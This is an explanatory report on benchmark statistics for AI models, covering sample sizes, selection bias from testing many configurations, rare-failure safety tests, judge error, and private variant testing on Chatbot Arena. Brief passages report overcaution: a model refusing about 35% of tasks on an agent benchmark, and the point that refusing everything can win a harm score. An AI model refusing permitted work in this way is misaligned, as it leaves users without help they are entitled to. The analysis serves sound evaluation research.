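Standard sample-size calculators can give the wrong number here because many are designed for two separate sets of items. Kotawala considers two systems with 65% and 60% accuracy whose results have a correlation of 0.30. A paired test needs 1,028 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala tried give 515 if the user multiplies their output by 1 minus the correlation. This adjustment is natural but incorrect, because the three tools report the number of items for each of two separate groups and the adjustment leaves out half the variance.

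### Unresolved pairs on public leaderboards

Kotawala used this kind of calculation to check whether existing benchmarks are large enough to detect the gaps shown on leaderboards. A pair of models counts as resolved if the benchmark has enough items to give a two-sided 5% test at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the displayed size. This is equivalent to requiring a lead of at least 2.80 standard errors.

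The first data set had five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Of the 40 pairs, eleven were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points, and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every pair with a larger gap was resolved. The second data set had the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved.

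| Method | 40 pairs on four benchmarks | 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One test per pair | 11 unresolved | 4 unresolved |
| Bonferroni correction | 14 | 4 |
| Repeated testing as data accumulate | 14 | 5 |
| Questions grouped by subject | – | 6 |

Grouping by subject had the most striking effect on the comparison between the models ranked fourth and fifth. Their gap was 6.6 points, with 1,871 wins and 1,076 losses. Detecting it would take 433 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 with whole subjects as the unit. The fourth-ranked model is clearly better on this mix of subjects, but 14 subjects are weak evidence that it would also be better on others. The count also depends on the grouping. It was five when Kotawala split each subject in half and nine when the benchmark was divided into quarters by difficulty.

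A difference between two models can be statistically significant and still count as unresolved. The models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro differed by 0.86 points with a p value of 0.008, but resolving that pair would take 13,086 questions. The other three unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro were not significant even on an ordinary test. These were older open models, but a smaller trial with newer models, including GPT-5.5, also had an unresolved pair, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were 2.8 points apart on 1,350 questions.

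### What a failure to reject means

A p value above 0.05 may mean only that the benchmark had too few questions to show a real lead. Kotawala stresses that an unresolved gap is not evidence that two models are equal.

Power calculated from the observed lead doesn't help distinguish a benchmark that is too small from a true lack of improvement. It is only another way of writing the p value, and after a search the observed lead is probably too high. A better calculation uses the smallest lead that would matter in practice, chosen before the results are known. If the test had a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point lead and found nothing, a lead of that size is unlikely, but if the chance was only 15%, finding nothing is weak evidence against it.

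To show that no candidate is meaningfully better, the developer needs a different test. They first choose a margin, say 2 points, then calculate an upper limit for each candidate's true lead, equal to the measured lead plus 1.645 standard errors. If every limit is below the margin, the developer can conclude at the 5% level that no candidate leads by 2 points or more. This test needs no correction for the number of candidates, because every one of them has to pass.

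In the worked example, the upper limit on the winner's lead is 3.6 + 1.645 × 1.78, or 6.5 points, so the data don't rule out a large improvement. For a single candidate that has the same true accuracy as the comparison system and disagrees with it on 16% of items, an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point lead requires about 2,500 items.

Adding items after an inconclusive result and testing again until the p value falls below 0.05 raises the risk of a false alarm with each test. Some methods allow continual checking, but in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data they required 2.15 times as many items. Comparing only the winner with the comparison system, once and on new items, usually takes less computation. With a single candidate, a true lead of 3.6 points needs about 760 new items for an 80% chance of detection, and the other 19 configurations don't have to run again.

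## Applying the test to safety scores

A safety benchmark usually counts failures, such as harmful or dishonest responses, so a lower score is better. The SPA test works unchanged if each acceptable response scores 1 and each failure scores 0, because a positive paired difference still means the candidate did better.

When a developer tests many configurations and picks the one with the lowest measured harm rate, that measurement tends to understate the configuration's true rate. Suppose 20 configurations each have a true harm rate of 0.8%, and the developer runs them all on 1,000 prompts. Each gives 8 harmful responses on average. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 gives 3.3 on average, and in about 24% of such searches at least one configuration gives 2 or fewer. The developer would report a harm rate of at most 0.2% in those searches, a quarter of the true rate.

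### Rare failures and exact tests

In this invented example, the comparison system gives 8 harmful responses on 1,000 prompts and the best of 20 configurations gives 2. The best configuration avoids seven of the comparison system's eight failures and adds one of its own, so the two systems differ on 8 prompts. Its lead is 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.28, so the studentized difference is 2.13 and the normal p value is 0.017.

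With only 8 disagreements, the exact coin-toss test from the worked example (a sign test) is more reliable than the normal curve. The chance of at least 7 heads in 8 tosses is 9/256, or 0.035, about twice the p value from the normal curve. Neither p value is corrected for the search. Multiplying the exact p value by 20 gives 0.70, and even the more lenient normal formula from the worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, gives 0.16.

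The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it can only redraw the same few informative prompts. Suppose another candidate differs from the comparison system on a single prompt, where it does better. Its studentized difference is 1, the highest value a candidate with one disagreement can get from real data. But its bootstrap value exceeds 2.13 whenever that prompt is drawn at least four times, which happens in about 1.9% of resamples. For rare failures, as for small benchmarks, the exact test with a Bonferroni correction is safer.

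This benchmark was too small for any of the 20 candidates to pass that test. The best one needs at least nine wins, but a candidate can win only where the comparison system fails, which happens just eight times. The developer could have learned this before the search by counting those failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per system, if the systems are run on separate prompts and there is no search over configurations. Two widely used benchmarks are much smaller. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has only a 23% chance of detecting that fall, and HarmBench, with 400, has a 19% chance. Running both systems on the same prompts reduces the number needed. If the candidate fixes half of the failures and adds none, the exact test needs about 1,300 prompts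 for one candidate and 2,300 for the best of 20.

### No difference and no failures

Candidates often match the comparison system on every prompt of a safety benchmark, because both systems may have no failures. Unless the analyst excludes such a candidate, its studentized difference is zero divided by zero. The program may then stop with an error or return a p value of 0 or 1, depending on how it handles undefined values. If the comparison system has no failures, no candidate can beat it on that benchmark, however safe the candidate is.

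A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. By Kaur's figures, the limit is 0.57% after no failures on 520 prompts and 0.14% after none on 2,100.

For the best of 20 configurations, a Bonferroni correction replaces the 5% with 0.25%, which doubles the limit to about 6/n. The table shows why the best configuration needs a higher limit. It assumes 1,000 prompts and 20 configurations with the same true harm rate and independent errors.

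| True harm rate | Chance that one configuration has no failures | Chance that at least one of 20 has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | less than 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 37% | over 99.9% |

The developer should also state whether a rate refers to prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which counted failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a failure is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, though, and the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful can't be calculated from the published numbers.

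### Judge error in a published comparison

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) re-examined a claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than leading models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, on two public prompt sets, StrongREJECT and XSTest.

| Measure | Prompts | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two-sided p value |
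|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, automated judge | 313 | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Harmful requests handled safely, human labels | 313 | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests answered | 250 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The automated judge scored both models' safety too low, by 11.1 points for Claude and 4.5 for o1. That 6.6-point difference accounts for most of o1's apparent lead of 8.6 points. Even if o1 had been the best of 20 candidates, its lead would have passed a one-sided test with a Bonferroni correction, at a p value of 0.04, because correcting for a search does not remove a judge's bias towards one system. Beyer and colleagues add that larger internal data sets support the original claim. They calculated their p values as if the two systems had answered separate prompts, so a paired test might have been more sensitive.

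Judges seem to agree less about harm than about refusals. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two automated judges' ratings correlated at 0.990 for refusals of harmless requests, but only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline cases. In *AILuminate* (2025), Ghosh, Luger and colleagues identify judge error as the largest source of error they observed for the safety benchmark of the same name, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. This error can make a system's plausible scores span several grades.

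When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses produces about 10 false alarms on 1,000 prompts, more than the 8 real failures in the example. A search may then favor wording that the judge flags less often, even if it is no safer. People should therefore check every flagged response from both systems, without knowing which system wrote it, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they found that one of the seven "fixed" failures had been harmless, the uncorrected exact p value would rise from 0.035 to 0.063.

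### Winning by refusing harmless requests

A configuration that refuses every request gives no harmful responses and may well get the best score in the search. Benchmarks therefore need harmless prompts too. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, and a good system should refuse the first and answer the second.

One setting can change a model's safety ranking with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives results with and without the system prompt (standing instructions) used on claude.ai. Adding the prompt raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, and the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 0.34%. The model ranked last of five without the prompt, but with it was almost level with the leader among the four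 models tested on claude.ai.

The measured loss of usefulness depends heavily on the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in under 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators found the model refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The harmless prompts used in the test should therefore resemble users' real requests.

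A developer who requires both safety and usefulness first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss of usefulness. A candidate passes only if the data show that its harm rate is lower than the comparison system's and that its loss of usefulness is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call the usefulness check a non-inferiority test.

Suppose the margin is 2 points on 1,000 harmless prompts. The candidate refuses 25 prompts that the comparison system answers, and the comparison system refuses 10 that the candidate answers, so the measured loss is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.59. The 95% upper limit on the loss is 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.59, or 2.5 points. The candidate fails because this limit exceeds the margin, even though the measured loss does not.

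Running the SPA test once for harm and once for usefulness would not be enough, because different candidates could cause the two rejections. A simple valid method is to calculate both p values for each candidate, keep the larger one and multiply it by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, though, only a measured loss of about 0.3 points or less would pass in this example. A less strict approach is to pick the winner on the harmful prompts alone, then test its usefulness on harmless prompts not used in the search. The usefulness test then has only one candidate, so a measured loss of up to 1.0 points would pass.

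### Searching for the worst case

An evaluator who looks for conditions in which a system fails also reports an extreme result, but here the extreme is what the evaluator wants to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines worst-query risk as the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour on any single query among a given number of queries. If an evaluator finds a harmful response and can reproduce it, the system can produce that response regardless of how many attempts the evaluator made, so the finding needs no correction for the search.

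The size of the maximum is harder to estimate. If a system has a true harm rate of 5% in each of 20 conditions, and the evaluator independently runs 100 prompts in each, the highest measured rate will be about 9.4% on average. Rerunning the worst condition on fresh samples removes this bias from the estimate for that condition. The measured maximum can also be too low if the evaluator draws too few samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the worst-query risk among a much larger number of queries, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

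A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and bases each one on the last, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial, because the attempts aren't independent. How much a failed search should change the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how well the search separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure divides those odds by 9. If it would still succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of safe ones, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by running the search on a model known to have the dangerous ability.

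Developers may also want the configuration with the best worst case. They then need to correct for choosing among configurations, but not for taking the maximum over conditions. They can do this by fixing a set of conditions in advance, running every configuration in all of them, and counting a prompt as a failure if any condition produces a harmful response. This gives a table of ones and zeros, to which they can apply the SPA test or, if failures are rare, the exact test.

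### Safer than the comparison system, or safe enough

A candidate that cuts the harm rate from 30% to 20% on 1,000 prompts would easily pass the SPA test, yet it would still give a harmful response to one prompt in five. The test checks only for improvement over the baseline, but a decision to release a system usually depends on whether its harm rate is low enough.

AILuminate's grades mix relative and fixed thresholds. In version 1.0, a system gets "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. The reference comes from the best-scoring smaller open models, so the standard should rise as those models improve. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, at 0.1% violations. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts with no violations to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that threshold. Ghosh and colleagues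 themselves warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

In the rare-failure example, the winner's 2 harmful responses on 1,000 prompts give a 95% upper limit of 0.63% on its harm rate. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, the limit rises to 1.0%, above the comparison system's measured rate of 0.8%.

Whether a rate is acceptable depends on the number of requests and the severity of the harm. At a true rate of 0.2%, a million similar requests would produce about 2,000 harmful responses. Real requests may also differ from the benchmark's prompts. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts can't be used to limit estimates of harm elsewhere without an assumption linking the two.

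Kaur also shows that the evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. To justify release, a test that finds no harm has to divide the odds that the system is unsafe by at least 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000. For much rarer harms, no affordable benchmark is large enough, and a developer needs other kinds of evidence.

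## When the number of configurations tried is not disclosed

The SPA test needs item scores for every candidate, but a company that announces a new model usually publishes only the winner's score. At best, an outsider can get item-level results for the winner and a public rival, which are enough to calculate the lead, its standard error and the ordinary p value. But the size of lead that luck could have produced depends on the number of candidates and how strongly their results were correlated, which usually only the company knows.

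An outsider can still estimate how large a search the lead would survive. The quickest way is to divide 0.05 by the ordinary p value, which is a Bonferroni correction in reverse. The 3.6-point lead in the worked example has an exact p value of 0.028, so it would not survive a search of even two candidates. The 7.2-point lead, with an exact p value of 0.00009, would survive a search of about 550. If the two public systems have no published item scores, the outsider can use the larger, unpaired standard error, which is cautious as long as both systems tend to fail on the same items.

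### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of wins and losses, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their matchups. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names.

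Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much developers used this option. Arena leaves private models out of the battle data it releases, so they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model consistently named one company, they attributed it to that company. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Including Arena's leaderboard for image understanding raised Meta's total to 43.

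These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The three months also included the run-up to a major Meta release, which may exaggerate the difference between Meta and its rivals. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. But private testing was clearly common. By its second anniversary in 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests.

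The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard also differed from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said it was a version customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the public version as a separate entry.

### How large the advantage is

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who enters several variants and keeps only the highest score. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than without private testing. One of the paper's summaries still gives an older estimate of about 100 points for 10 variants. They also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

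Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes raise the best score by only about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the simulation combined two effects of testing many variants. The developer can pick a variant that is truly better, which the operators consider part of what a leaderboard is for, or one that was just lucky.

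A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of how much luck adds to the best score. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a variant's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high, or slightly less if some votes are ties. For luck alone to add 50 points with 20 variants, the standard error would have to be 27 points. The simulated gain must therefore come mostly from real differences between variants, unless they received far fewer than 3,000 votes each.

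The scores of the identical copies of Aya Vision had standard errors of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between them is unremarkable, as Arena argued. But a developer who keeps the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

If only some companies test many variants, a comparison between companies can be unfair even when the chosen variant is truly better and its score isn't misleading. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants. Arena answered that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024.

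New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If Arena pools 2,000 new votes with 3,000 private ones, an 11-point overstatement falls to about 7 points. A score calculated only from votes cast after the developer chose the variant would not have this bias.

In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applies to any model tested anonymously before release, until the model has received "enough fresh votes".

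Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and get the results privately. Developers who offer a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish that number or the losing scores. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

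### How many private variants a lead can withstand

Yang and Chen developed a method for cases where the number of configurations tried is undisclosed. Their null hypothesis has the same form as Hansen's, with a developer's k private variants as the candidates. They calculate the largest k at which the published lead would still be significant, without trying to estimate the actual k. This is similar to psychologist Robert Rosenthal's "file-drawer number" from 1979, the number of unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

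The calculation uses three numbers:

- z is the published lead divided by its standard error.
- b is the correlation between the winner's score and the comparison system's score, which an outsider can estimate from their item results.
- a is the correlation between the scores of two private variants, which the outsider has to assume.

The formulas from the worked example then apply, except that k is unknown. The correlation between two variants' leads is

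r = 1 − (1 − a) / (2(1 − b)),

and the chance that the best of k variants leads by at least z standard errors, if all of them equal the comparison system, is

p(k) = 1 − ∫ φ(h) Φ((z − √r h)/√(1 − r))ᵏ dh.

Because p(k) rises with k, the largest k for which p(k) is at most 0.05 is the most variants that could have been tried with the lead still significant at the 5% level. Repeating the calculation for different values of a gives what Yang and Chen call a sensitivity curve.

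```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import norm

def p_value(z, k, a, b):
    r = 1 - (1 - a) / (2*(1 - b))      # must be at least 0 and below 1
    h = np.linspace(-8.5, 8.5, 4001)
    none = norm.cdf((z - np.sqrt(r)*h) / np.sqrt(1 - r))**k
    return 1 - np.sum(norm.pdf(h) * none) * (h[1] - h[0])

k = 0
while k < 1000 and p_value(2.61, k + 1, a=0.56, b=0.567) <= 0.05:
    k = k + 1
print(k)                               # 17
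```

Like Hansen's upper p value, this calculation assumes every variant performs as well as the comparison system. It can't discount poor variants as the consistent p value does, because their scores are undisclosed.

If a is close to 1, the variants are practically copies and get the same score, so any lead that passes an ordinary test also passes after correction for any number of variants. If a equals 2b − 1, r is zero and the result is the Šidák correction for independent tests. If a is lower, the formula no longer applies and the outsider has to use Bonferroni.

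### Why the lowest correlation matters

The private variants in a real search are not all equally similar, so Yang and Chen set a to the lowest correlation between any two of them. By Slepian's inequality, if several normally distributed scores have the same means and variances, raising the correlations between them can only reduce the chance that the highest one exceeds a given level. Using the lowest correlation therefore gives a p value that is too high, if anything.

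Using the average correlation gives no such guarantee. Suppose nine variants correlate with one another at 0.95, and a tenth correlates with each of them at 0.45. The average over all pairs is 0.85, even though the tenth variant had a largely separate chance of a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's checks on single benchmarks, using the average made the p value too low in 4 of 96 cases. Using the minimum never made it too low by more than simulation noise.

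The table shows how the correlation affects a search with 27 variants, the number Singh and colleagues found for Meta. Its values are calculated with b = 0.5, which makes r equal to a.

| Lowest correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Independent tries that would need the same lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

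A single variant would need a lead of 1.64 standard errors, and a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants would require 2.90. The last column comes from solving 1 − Φ(c)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, where c is the lead needed. The 27 variants count as only 5 to 19 independent tries because much of the luck is common to all of them. At a correlation of 0.86, the part of each difference unique to one variant has a standard deviation 37% as large as that of the whole difference. At 0.42, it is 76% as large.

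Yang and Chen measured similar correlations in public models. They examined 12 families of related models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models by their average score on six benchmarks. The average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the lowest for any pair was 0.565. Yang and Chen also trained three families of 20 variants each by fine-tuning a model on different data and with different settings. In those families, the lowest correlations were between 0.42 and 0.45.

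The training method affected the correlations more than the choice of base model did. Among ten variants trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the lowest correlation was 0.72. A larger family tends to have a lower minimum correlation because it has more pairs, so a small public family can make a large private search look safer than it is. All these figures come from resampling individual questions, and resampling whole subjects instead can change them considerably.

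To check the formula, Yang and Chen took the 12 public families and treated everything except the winner's score as hidden. They set all variants equal to the comparison system and repeated the selection on 100,000 bootstrap samples. In every family, the formula's p value was at least as high as the share of samples with a lead as large as the winner's. The same was true in 17 of 18 similar checks on the families they had trained. The exception was a small model whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63% to between 14% and 41% after fine-tuning, which violated the assumption that all scores are equally variable. A version of the formula that allows for unequal variances fixed the problem.

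### What the audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard found

Yang and Chen applied the method to the 394 pairs of adjacent models from different developers on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The higher-ranked model's lead fails even an ordinary test in 391 pairs, so hidden variants could affect the verdict on only three. The table shows these three leads and two claims from the leaderboard's second version. The last column assumes 27 variants with a lowest correlation of 0.56.

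| Leaderboard version and rank | Lead in standard errors | Variants it withstands under Bonferroni | Result with 27 correlated variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, rank 1 | 2.61 | 11 | Fails |
| First, rank 2 | 3.26 | 88 | Formula does not apply |
| First, rank 3 | 1.81 | 1 | Fails |
| Second, rank 1 | 2.44 | 6 | Fails |
| Second, rank 4 | 3.01 | 38 | Passes |

The formula doesn't apply to the second-ranked model because its score correlated at 0.874 with its rival's. The private variants would need to correlate with one another at 0.748 (2 × 0.874 − 1) or higher. The claim still passes a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants.

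Yang and Chen examined a range of 5 to 27 variants. Of the 394 claims, only the first-place claim had a result that depended on the number of variants within that range. Its lead was about 1.05 points. On the basic calculation, it survives correction for up to 13 variants if the lowest correlation between them is 0.42, and up to 17 if it is 0.56.

These numbers are calculated as if the standard error and b were known, but both are estimated from the winner's own results. A search may favour a variant whose estimates are also off by luck. Yang and Chen therefore replace each estimate with a cautious limit, set aside 0.005 of the 0.05 error rate for the chance that the limits are wrong, and test at the remaining 0.045. With 27 variants, the cautious standard error alone reduces the lead from 2.61 to 2.46 standard errors.

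| Lowest correlation between variants | Basic calculation | Allowing for error in b | Allowing for error in b and the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 variants | 11 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 82 | 30 |

The first-place claim holds up with 27 variants only if the lowest correlation is at least 0.69 on the basic calculation, or 0.85 with both adjustments. The highest value Yang and Chen measured for that lowest correlation, on a comparable average score, was 0.79. The claim is therefore reasonable if the developer tried about five variants, but weak if it tried 20 or more. The fourth-place claim on the second version holds up with 27 variants under every adjustment in the audit.

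Of the top 30 claims on the second version, five passed an ordinary test and two still passed with 27 variants. Both versions rank older open models, many fine-tuned from Llama 2 and other models of its time, so these results may not apply to leads between current systems.

Yang and Chen also analysed 135,632 public battles from Chatbot Arena. Each model there takes part in different battles, and the errors of two models from the same company were almost uncorrelated. Two variants' leads therefore share only the comparison system's error. This makes the correlation r between the leads about 0.5, and 27 variants count as about 16 independent tries. If the comparison system has many more votes than the variants, its error is small and the count is closer to 27. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead was only 1.0 standard errors, which would not be significant in an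 ordinary test even if Meta had tried no other variants.

### What the curve cannot settle

The curve doesn't estimate how many variants a developer tried. The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena and is only a reference point for other leaderboards. The first Open LLM Leaderboard received 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3.2% of the organisations submitted at least 27. But these counts cover only public entries, and may be unrelated to how many variants an organisation tried privately before each one.

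The lowest correlation is also an assumption, because Yang and Chen measured it only in public models, not in the private checkpoints of leading AI companies. An outsider should calculate the curve over a wide range of correlations and check whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the Bonferroni number is safer to quote.

If a lead fails the test, a search of the assumed size could have produced it by luck. This isn't evidence that the company ran a large private search. The method takes the published pair as given, so it doesn't correct for someone picking the most impressive of several hundred comparisons on a leaderboard. It also doesn't cover variants built in response to earlier benchmark results, because it assumes that the set of variants was fixed in advance.

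### What disclosure would allow

Each additional piece of information removes an assumption.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can calculate |
|---|---|
| Item scores of the winner and the comparison system | The ordinary p value and the sensitivity curve |
| Also the number of candidates | A Bonferroni correction, and the lowest correlation at which the lead would pass |
| Also the lowest correlation between candidates' scores | One corrected p value that treats all candidates as equals |
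| Item scores of all candidates | The SPA test, which discounts clearly poor candidates |

Full disclosure can help an honest developer. In the worked example with 80 added failures, an outsider who knew only the number of candidates and the correlation would get the upper p value of 0.37 instead of the consistent p value of 0.19. With a somewhat larger lead, that difference could determine whether the result is statistically significant.

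Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every private variant permanently. They also propose a public limit on private testing, such as three variants per developer at a time, and want developers to disclose how many variants they tested before a launch. A limit would reduce the advantage of large companies, but a correction would still be needed because a developer testing three variants at a time can test many over several months.

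Yang and Chen's proposal would require less of developers. A leaderboard operator could ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the set before seeing any benchmark results, then publish the sensitivity curve beside the score. Yang and Chen caution that a declared number alone doesn't prove the developer fixed the set in advance.

On a site like Arena, the operator already has the private variants' results and could calculate a corrected p value without revealing the losing models. The test would have to resample votes, because Arena's models don't all answer the same prompts. The correction would cover only the variants tested on the site, so the developer would still have to report any selection done elsewhere on the same kind of data. Testing the chosen model again on new items or votes avoids the need for that report.

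## When each new configuration is built from earlier results

The SPA test assumes that the candidates were fixed independently of the items that score them. Its bootstrap redraws the items but keeps the same candidates. In an adaptive search, where the results of earlier candidates shape later ones, a different draw of items would have led to different candidates. The bootstrap can't reproduce this, so the p value may be far too low even if the search log is complete.

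*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a search accepts changes that are not real improvements. The first two, the winner's curse and repeated testing, would occur even with new items in every round, and corrections that count the tests can deal with them. The third is that later candidates adapt to the items, which happens only when the search reuses items.

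A developer who writes 20 prompts in advance, or saves a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps and scores them all at the end, has a fixed list of configurations. But if the developer resumes training from the best-scoring checkpoint, or adds training data on the topics where the model did worst, the later checkpoints depend on the benchmark items. Prompt optimizers work this way by design. OPRO, for example, has a language model propose new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. *PACE* (2026) lists many agents that keep or discard changes according to benchmark performance, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. This dependence doesn't invalidate the test if the search uses only items that don't count toward the final score.

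### Why a complete list can be too short

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe a simple search that produces a high score from random guesses. Suppose a benchmark has 400 yes-or-no questions, and a developer tries 100 candidates that answer at random. The comparison system is the average of many random guessers, so it scores 0.5 on every item. The developer keeps the candidates that got more than half the items right, usually about 48 of them, and builds a new candidate that answers each question with their majority vote.

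By luck alone, the 48 candidates each got about 52% of the items right. If 48 voters are each right 52% of the time, their majority vote is right about 61% of the time. On new questions the vote would be right only 50% of the time, because it consists of random guesses.

The search log lists all 101 candidates, but it is too short because the vote depends on which of the other 100 did well. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, each with its own vote, and the log includes only the one that occurred. When the test corrects for only the 101 logged candidates, the vote passes easily, with a corrected p value below 0.001. With a standard error of 2.5 points, it leads the comparison system by about 4.5 standard errors, while the best of 101 independent candidates would need a lead of only 3.3 standard errors to pass at the 5% level. A fixed list would need more than 100,000 random guessers to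 have an even chance of producing a score this high.

Hardt and Recht also compare how fast the largest gap between a measured and a true score can grow with k candidates and n items. It grows roughly like √(log k / n) when the candidates are fixed in advance, but can grow like √(k/n) in an adaptive search. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.4 and the second by 10. The adaptive rate is a worst case, and ordinary tuning exploits the items much less efficiently than the majority vote does.

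### Searching on some items and testing on others

The simplest remedy is to search on one set of items, freeze a shortlist, and run the SPA test on fresh items. Because the search never used the fresh items, the shortlist can't have adapted to them. Only the shortlisted candidates go into the test, however many others the developer tried.

This either reduces precision or requires writing new items. The table uses the worked example, where the standard error is 1.78 points on 500 items and the differences have a correlation of 0.5.

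| Final test | Lead needed to pass at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 20 candidates fixed in advance, all 500 items | 4.7 points |
| 1 frozen candidate, 250 items held back from the search | 4.1 points |
| 5 frozen candidates, 250 items held back | 5.6 points |
| 1 frozen candidate, 500 new items | 2.9 points |
| 5 frozen candidates, 500 new items | 4.0 points |

Holding back half the items can therefore reduce statistical power less than correcting for 20 candidates does, provided the developer tests only one candidate on the held-out half. But the developer then has only 250 items for the search, and is more likely to pick a mediocre candidate.

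Questions about the same passage should stay on the same side of the split. The comparison system has to run on the fresh items too, since these may be harder or easier than the old ones. If the shortlist fails and the developer uses the results to improve it, the next test needs another set of fresh items.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) builds this separation into its rules. Coding agents have four hours on one GPU to improve a training algorithm, and can check their progress as often as they like using a substitute measure that takes little compute. They never see the final measure. After they submit their code, the organisers run it from scratch and score the resulting model with an evaluator chosen in advance.

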